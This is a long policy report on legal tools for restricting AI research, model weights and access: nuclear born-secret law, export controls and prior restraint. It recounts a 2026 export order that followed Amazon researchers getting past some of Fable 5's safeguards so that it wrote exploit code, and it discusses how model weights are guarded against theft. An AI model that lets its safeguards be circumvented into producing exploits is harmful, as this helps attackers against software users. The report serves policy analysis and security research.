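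The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes much further. It covers "restricted data", meaning information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of bomb materials, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a government document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule. Anyone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

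The rule applies to private research, but only on nuclear subjects. It does not cover papers about reinforcement learning, or methods for finding software flaws or designing viruses. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for one. Deciding what the law covers would be difficult, because the same training method can improve both a model's mathematics and its hacking, whereas a bomb design is easy to recognise. An official reading about GRPO in early 2024, when it had produced only a modest gain, would have had little reason to think it needed to be secret.

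General-purpose models might still break the existing law by producing nuclear information. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue that a model's instructions for building a bomb could count as restricted data even if the model assembled them entirely from public sources. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. Filters are very hard to enforce on an open-weight model, and if users can extract nuclear information from it, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training put the information there.

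The developer would also need reason to believe the information would be used to harm the country. Zhang and Henderson think a court might infer this quite easily, especially if the developer had publicly warned that its models could pose nuclear risks. That would create a bad incentive, since developers who test for such risks and report them would be easier to prosecute than those who don't.

No court has tested this theory, and it becomes harder to apply as models improve. A model good enough at physics might work out a weapon design from basic principles, without having stored one. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. By the same reasoning, almost any sufficiently capable open-weight model could eventually become restricted data. Zhang and Henderson want the government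 to set clear thresholds and help developers test models before release, because nobody can take back the weights afterwards. They also question whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people will soon have access to models that can reconstruct it.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the office can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can go to prison, and one who obeys can claim compensation.

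Secrecy orders can cover private inventions. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he had tried to patent. The government withdrew it after protests. But an AI laboratory can avoid the system by not applying for a patent. It can keep a method as a trade secret or publish it, and an order cannot make a paper secret again once people have read it.

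### Export controls on knowledge

Export controls are the broadest of the four powers because they cover privately developed technology and do not depend on a patent application or a government contract. The Commerce Department lists controlled items and decides which exports need a licence. An export need not cross a border. If a company in San Francisco explains a controlled method to a Chinese engineer in its office, the law can treat the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. This rule matters a great deal to AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers.

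The department can act faster than by adding an item to the public control list if it sends an "is informed" letter, notifying a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports because of the risk of a dangerous use or user. In June 2026 the government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

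The export rules generally stop applying once information is public. Technology or software counts as published when anyone can obtain it, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website, and is free to share it. A researcher can also send a manuscript to a foreign journal editor for publication without a licence. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication, which shows that the government chose the exclusion and could narrow it. Narrowing it much further for AI papers would run into the constitutional protection of speech.

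Another exclusion covers fundamental research, research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share and on which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The idea comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The directive concerns federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development. The White House (1985) promised to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

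Those words left some room for control. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* welcomed the promise not to restrict the products of fundamental research but found a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. It also reported that classification would be the main means of control where national security did affect such research. The directive is presidential policy, so a later president can change it. Universities still rely heavily on it. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) says the directive is meant to keep both the conduct and the results of fundamental research free of deemed-export restrictions.

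The two exclusions give the government more power over companies that publish less. A university group that intends to publish its training method can usually discuss it with foreign students. A frontier laboratory that keeps a similar method secret for commercial reasons cannot claim the same protection, so the Commerce Department could control the method. Export law therefore does little to stop a company that wants to publish, although it can help a company keep its own secrets.

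### The control on weights that never took effect

In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to apply export controls to model weights through its AI diffusion rule, which also dealt with chips. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights to many destinations, with exceptions for some trusted companies and countries.

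The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download something better. More closed models would therefore have become exempt whenever a stronger open model appeared. With open models only months behind, many closed models would probably have become exempt within a year of release, unless their developers had used so much computing that no open model matched them.

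The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so nobody learned whether the control on model weights would have worked. The control could have made a company guard a closed model more carefully, but it would not have prevented that company from publishing the model.

### When can a court stop publication?

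A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it is published. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. Punishing a speaker after publication is easier to justify, because the speech has reached the public and a court can judge its actual effects.

The best-known test of this rule came in 1971, when the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication. Lawyers usually read the case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Classification alone was not enough to stop a newspaper that had obtained the documents.

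*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is a rare case in which the government won an order blocking publication. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and collected public information for a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it connected ideas that nobody had previously disclosed together. A federal judge agreed and temporarily blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act.

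About six months later, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published its article. No higher court ruled on whether the judge was right, so the case is a weak precedent for AI.

The government would also struggle to meet the same standard for a paper on training AI models. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. A reader would have to get the chips, train a model and then misuse it, so the damage would be neither direct nor immediate. Congress had expressly allowed courts to block disclosures of nuclear data, but it has passed no equivalent law for AI methods.

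The government would have a stronger case for an injunction against publishing a working attack on the cryptography that protects banks. Even then, a publisher's lawyer would quote the government's December 2026 statement that the AI companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and the government would have to explain it.

### Encryption code as speech

In the 1990s, US export rules classed much encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed a licence, and he sued. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear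 the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The panel's opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although lawyers still cite its reasoning.

The US government let Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

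### Are algorithms speech and weights not?

Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of MIRI use these cases to argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models but not the weights. They favour keeping dangerous models from release and wanted to know which restrictions could survive a lawsuit.

Engineers write algorithms in Python or plain English and discuss them with one another, so an algorithm resembles Bernstein's source code. Weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody reads or debates them one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. They may be reading too much into the case, because Bernstein was trying to publish source code and the court did not need to decide whether object code was protected.

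They then compare two policies. If the government classified AI research, it would have to forbid people from publishing it, and courts would probably require proof of near-certain damage, as in the Pentagon Papers case. If it instead required a licence to release a model, courts would probably treat that as an administrative restraint. The government can defend such a restraint if officials follow clear standards and decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

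There are good objections to the distinction between algorithms and weights. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a university team may release them for the same reason Bernstein released his program. Training code is a working tool as well as an explanation. A court could easily find that both weights and training code involve speech.

This objection weakens the argument more than it weakens the conclusion. Mark and Scher cite cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software that breaks copy protection, sells investment advice or helps people make guns. Some of those courts accepted that code can be speech but let the government regulate what the code does. A court could treat model weights the same way, especially because anyone can run a model without understanding it. A paper that explains a method in English can't be run, so it should receive the most protection.

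The licensing standards would cause more legal trouble. If officials refuse to license a model because it can explain how to make a biological weapon, their decision depends partly on what the model might output. Courts call that a content-based restriction and ask whether it is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Mark and Scher expect national security to qualify as such an interest. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

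But that ban concerned help given in coordination with named groups, and the Court did not restrict independent advocacy. A developer that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with terrorists, even if some of them download the file. The case supports government action against future dangers, but it less strongly supports stopping a release to the general public.

Licensing would also need new legislation. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can license frontier models or classify AI research generally. The government did restrict some access without a new law through its export order of June 2026. But that order applied only to foreign nationals, which is much narrower than a licensing system,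 and issuing it does not prove that a court would uphold it.

Even with a new law, writing the rules could take longer than open models take to catch up. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and another review of up to 90 days. Together these steps could take up to 240 days, or about eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. AISI estimated that open models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Congress could shorten the procedure, and there are exceptions for emergencies, military matters and foreign affairs. But Congress would probably still have to pass the law before anyone built the model it was worried about.

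### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China's government has broader powers to order secrecy. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and can apply when a Chinese person or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner. A separate export catalogue has restricted some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation systems, since the same year. The State Secrets Law covers scientific and technological secrets. Publishers cannot rely on courts to block government censorship as they can in the United States. These powers did not stop DeepSeek from publishing R1's method and weights, so a government's legal authority is a poor guide to whether it will use it.

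The European Union regulates models more than research papers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and protect the models against theft, even when they publish the weights. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The EU's export rules control listed technology but exclude basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

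Under Britain's Export Control Act 2002, ministers may restrict ordinary scientific communication or the publication of information only if the restriction is necessary and goes no further than necessary. A minister could therefore try to restrict a dangerous AI paper, but would have to justify doing so. The patent office can also keep an application secret when publication might harm national security.

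### A paper that is already online

Even after thousands of people have downloaded a paper describing a dangerous training method, a court could in principle order an American website to remove it. But the government would have to justify suppressing information that its adversaries may already have. Its case would be weaker than in *The Progressive*, which ended after one small newspaper published a letter. The order also would not reach copies on most foreign servers.

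The law is more useful against the person who released the paper. If an employee broke a confidentiality agreement, the company can sue, and if the paper contained classified information, the government can prosecute. A lawsuit or prosecution may discourage future leaks, but it does not make the method secret again.

Publication also removes only the published material from export control. An engineer who teaches foreign colleagues the unpublished details behind a paper may still need a licence if those details are controlled. Such details can matter in practice. The DAPO team could not reproduce DeepSeek's results using the published method alone. The government can still try to protect such details, along with the training data, code and weights, until the company releases them.

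## What happened when the United States restricted access to frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government used its export powers against an AI model that the public had been using for three days. Anthropic had already spent two months voluntarily limiting access to its strongest model, so readers can compare a company's restriction with a government's.

### From April to the order of 2 June

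Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. NDTV Profit's *Explained* puts their number at about 200, including the US government. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, the White House supported the restricted release, hoping that American companies and agencies would fix as many software flaws as possible before adversaries had a similar model.

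Unauthorised parties reportedly gained access to restricted models. Homeland Security Newswire gives this as one of two reasons the White House changed course in June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) mentions concerns about Chinese access to Mythos. A longer access list is harder to guard because each organisation's employees can misuse their accounts and its computers can be hacked.

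But many defenders were not on the list. On 13 May a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026) asked the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to expand controlled access for trusted defenders. The White House reportedly held up a wider rollout of Mythos, partly because computing power was short (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, so that officials can test it and strengthen important networks. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, among others, were to develop a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count. The framework followed in August, but the government did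 not publish it, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

The order was milder than some proposals. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had called for developers to prove that a model was safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. Leicht and Phillips-Robins attribute the order's voluntary approach to pushback from figures aligned with Silicon Valley.

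### The shutdown

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. The two share an underlying model, so someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of them. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the findings to Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

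At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for all customers.

The law professor Peter Swire told Scientific American that officials used export controls but that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". No agency has a general power to recall an AI model, but an order against foreigners had nearly the same effect.

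On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

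### What each side says about it

A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several of the outlet's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order. A source familiar with the calls said the company then dismissed the government's concerns. The official also said Anthropic had told the government that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

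A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. The source said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, the company was asked on the first call to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes but was given no details of the problem, and it never refused to fix anything. All these sources are anonymous and each has a side to defend, so their accounts are not enough to establish who behaved badly that Friday.

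A reportedly leaked version of the administration's letter applied to two named models. Officials also feared, more broadly, that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the controls on these grounds in *Under the Radar* and argues that companies' profits cannot come before Americans' safety.

The more important disagreement is about what Amazon's technique could do. FOX Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos 5. Anthropic called the technique narrow and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor flaws that were already known. If the FOX Business report is right, anyone with a Fable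 account could have had something like Mythos 5, but if Anthropic is right, the government shut down a model over something people could already do with other models.

### Could weaker models do the same?

In tests that Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. Anthropic then asked eight models to write the one piece of code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight succeeded, including Haiku 4.5, a small, low-priced Anthropic model. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight Chinese model, so no American order could withdraw it.

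This evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The test used the flaws in Amazon's report, and Anthropic itself calls those flaws simple. Eight models passing an easy test doesn't show how Fable would have done on a hard one with the same safeguards bypassed.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped set up the Pentagon's programme for rewarding people who report flaws, provided the closest thing to an outside check. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. The researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws, and needed several manual steps to get their result. She considered their requests ordinary defensive work and thought that any attempt to block them would make the model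 worse at fixing software.

She was not fully independent. Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion, and she signed an open letter against the controls. But she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising. She based her judgement on reading the paper and reported no tests of her own.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. He told Axios that Fable could not search the whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and find every security flaw (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). He said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully automatic attack, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

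Government researchers at CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful support, but Anthropic is reporting on a test of its own safeguards, and the finding concerns the safeguards in general more than the comparison with weaker models.

Anthropic's account is better supported than the claim that the technique unlocked Mythos. Moussouris and Stamos both knew something about the findings and agreed with the company, while the claim about Mythos rests on what administration officials told reporters. A published test by someone with no stake in the dispute would be better evidence than all of these statements.

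Officials also had to decide before most of this evidence existed. They had a report that some safeguards had failed on a model built from the same weights as the strongest hacking model on sale, and they could not have known within a few hours how far the failure went. A pause of a few days was defensible even if the report later turned out to be minor, because a hosted model can be restored and the harm from a serious attack may be irreversible. Keeping Fable offline for 19 days is harder to justify, since testing weaker models on the same flaws would take much less time.

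### What the shutdown cost defenders

The signatories of the open letter asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. There were 126 of them when SC Media reported on the letter and nearly 150 about a day later, including security chiefs and other executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that the order took good tools away from defenders while attackers could still use other models. They also objected to the process and asked for rules based on scientific evidence and applied openly.

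The letter's signatories weakened their case by calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If that is true, defenders could have switched to another model and lost little. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other, and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the controls, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

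The two claims are partly compatible. A model that finds the same flaws as its rivals but needs less supervision would save a security team many hours without giving an attacker anything new. Nobody has counted the flaws that went unpatched because of the shutdown, but most defenders probably lost little, since Fable's safeguards already blocked so much security work that professionals joked about its launch.

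Glasswing partners lost more, because Mythos 5 was the strongest model available to them for this work. The approved American organisations got it back after two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. If those included Mythos Preview, the partners could continue with that older version.

The lasting harm came from Anthropic's fix, a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* predicts that this will make defensive work with Fable even harder. Moussouris had warned of this two weeks earlier.

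The restrictions also affected ordinary businesses, many of which had built Fable into their own software, sometimes through settings that switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. Greenberg Traurig warned them that a foreign employee's use of a restricted model through a company tool could also count as an export. A business would therefore have to know which model each of its tools was calling and who was using the tool.

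Reporting the problem also hurt Amazon. It is Anthropic's largest investor, and its findings led to the suspension of Anthropic's two newest models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if a developer discovers a dangerous biological ability in its next model and has no duty to tell the government, its executives might say nothing because of what happened to Anthropic. Officials would then lose time to prepare.

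### A voluntary system with an export order behind it

In late June, two weeks after the export order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied without a second order and postponed the public launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the process was not "quite" what the company thought optimal. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the government as barring the release, and say that it lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month.

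The order of 2 June therefore became less voluntary in practice than on paper. A company may decline to share a model early, but it knows that the Commerce Department can take the model off the market at short notice. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and a large amount of computing power. It also asked for strong regulation applied equally to all leading developers.

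Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticised what he called "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought the Biden administration's proposed rules had been flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. He also pointed out that the office that stopped Fable was allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

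In the week after Trump signed the order, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, says CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw a struggle over who would evaluate models, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep its powers and receive more money.

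A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker, which is a reason to keep some test results secret. But CAISI had also published comparisons of models' abilities, which help companies decide what to prepare for. During the dispute over Fable, CAISI, the US government's main tester, could not publish its own view. The halt later ended for some of its work, and CAISI joined Britain's AISI in publishing the assessment of Kimi K3.

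### What it cost allies

The June directive treated all foreign nationals alike. A security engineer at a British hospital lost access along with a Russian intelligence officer. An American criminal was still formally allowed to use Fable. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to switch off a model a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

Britain then lost some of its early access for testing. AISI had been one of several groups that together spent thousands of hours searching Fable's safeguards for weaknesses before its launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, says the aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received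 the models. Stan (2026) quotes the White House's explanation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

Giving American networks a head start has some value if the model can break into them. But AISI tests models and does not sell them or pass them on to the public, so excluding it reduces the risk of misuse very little and leaves fewer people looking for failures before release. The exclusion was not permanent, and AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

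### From users to companies

In the autumn the administration paid more attention to how AI companies control their own models. At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. An intelligence chief brings knowledge of foreign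 threats, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins had warned in July that security agencies tend towards secrecy and central control, and have little experience of regulating businesses at home.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and others, and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Prosecution may deter some people from misusing a model, but it doesn't restrict who can obtain it.

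On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. These commitments deal with models that do things their developers did not intend, whereas the June directive dealt with people who might misuse a model. None of the new commitments limits who may use one.

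### How much time did the restrictions buy?

| Model | Who limited access | Which customers could use it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 200 vetted organisations | From April |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department, through its directive | None | 12 June to 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department | None, then selected US organisations from 26 June | 12 to 30 June |
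| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Vetted partners | Late June |

Anthropic's own restriction on Mythos Preview probably achieved the most. The public had no model that could build complete exploits without human help until GLM-5.3 appeared about five months later, if Anthropic's tests of that model are right. During those months Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such defenders might have needed only a few weeks. Some people outside the programme reportedly broke in and gained access to the model earlier, but a few intruders are a much smaller problem than a public release.

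The June directive kept Fable offline for 19 days. It barely delayed access to the ability that had alarmed officials, because anyone could use Kimi K2.7 or another model for the same task. It did give Anthropic a strong reason to fix the problem quickly, and it led to promises of earlier access for the government. Officials might have got both the fix and the promises without a shutdown if the anonymous source close to Anthropic is right that the company never refused to fix the problem, but that claim can't be tested now.

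Neither restriction covered the strongest models, which companies use internally before announcing them. The America First Policy Institute estimates that these models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. The directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a successor to Mythos reportedly finished training in late June without any controls. Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore have been barred from Mythos 5 but free to use its better successor. The institute wants companies to tell the government about a model as soon as it matches or beats their previous best on the classified benchmark, whether or not they plan to release it. That would help officials prepare, but it would not stop an employee or an intruder from taking the weights.

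## Can laboratories stop their models and methods from leaking?

An employee or intruder who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's involvement. A method can also leak when a researcher changes jobs, and a customer can reproduce part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. These leaks need different defences, and spending more on security does not help equally with all of them.

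### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard for protecting weights. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a laboratory's defences should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobby hackers and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
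| SL2 | Skilled individual hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 professionals, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget rises a thousandfold from SL3 to SL5, so defences that would stop a ransomware gang may do little against a determined state. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes an SL5 attacker whose hackers might attack the network while its spies recruited staff. Other specialists might tamper with hardware or measure a building's power use for clues about the model's design.

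A laboratory could keep its weights in a building like those where US agencies handle classified material, with armed guards, no phones and no connection to outside networks. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not mean moving the whole company into such a building, because most laboratory work can be done without direct access to the full weights. The few people who need that access could work under rules like those the NSA adopted after Edward Snowden's leaks, which required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks.

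Selling access to a model makes its weights harder to protect, because the machines that hold them have to answer requests from the internet. Nevo said that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders can't extract its weights. Cryptographers have decades of experience showing that a key can sign millions of messages without being exposed, but AI developers have no comparable record with model weights. Researchers have already recovered pieces of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

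The size of the file helps the defender. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about 93 days, and someone has a good chance of noticing. Sending a page of text under the same limit takes a fraction of a second.

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including a limit on outgoing data. They were meant to stop criminals and most other outsiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale and short of SL4, although Anthropic's categories don't match RAND's exactly. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its safety framework and recommends higher ones for models that could automate AI research,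 but these recommendations don't show what level the company has reached. If the *Financial Times* is right that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could withstand espionage by a foreign state, neither company is at SL5, and probably neither is at SL4.

In 2026, Anthropic had security failures smaller than a leak of model weights. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* describes a week in which outsiders learned that the company had an unreleased model, Mythos, with much stronger hacking abilities, and the full source code of its programming tool Claude Code leaked. Rivals therefore knew such a model was possible before Anthropic chose to tell them. *AI #192*, by thezvi, reports that in October security testers used flaws in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's Slack, where staff exchange messages. The testers meant no harm, but a spy with the same access might have read about methods that Anthropic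 leaves out of its papers.

### People and short ideas

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, The Information (2026) reported. He had stayed less than two years, even though Google had reportedly spent $2.7 billion in 2024 on a deal that brought him back from Character.AI, a start-up he had left Google to co-found. California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

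A company can sue if a former employee takes its trade secrets. The National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft* explains that US law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. The owner must also have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A court can order the other side to stop using the information and pay damages.

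In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with technology companies in China. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The conviction may deter others, but Ding copied files for about a year, and convicting him does not restore the secrecy of anything other people have already read.

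Prosecutors in Ding's case had files to show the jury, but a company has much less to show if an engineer leaves with only what she remembers. Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection* gives the example of someone who knows which four approaches a team tried and abandoned, and why. To sue over that knowledge, the company would have to describe the failed approaches in detail, which could reveal them to the competitor it is suing. Mondaq recommends keeping a written record of failed experiments so that a court can identify the secret, but someone could steal that record.

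This kind of knowledge can be very valuable. The DAPO team could not match DeepSeek's score until it worked out, among other things, that its model had stopped exploring. An engineer who had seen the same failure could have explained it in a sentence or two.

Some ideas can leak in a single phrase. At the start of September 2026, two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, news reports said the model used "recurrent depth". Olson explains in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that this means passing information through the same layers of a network repeatedly, so the model can reason more without adding weights or writing out every step in words. Academics had studied the broader idea of reasoning without words for years, so a rival who heard the phrase could start from published papers, but would still have to work out how to use the method in a very large model.

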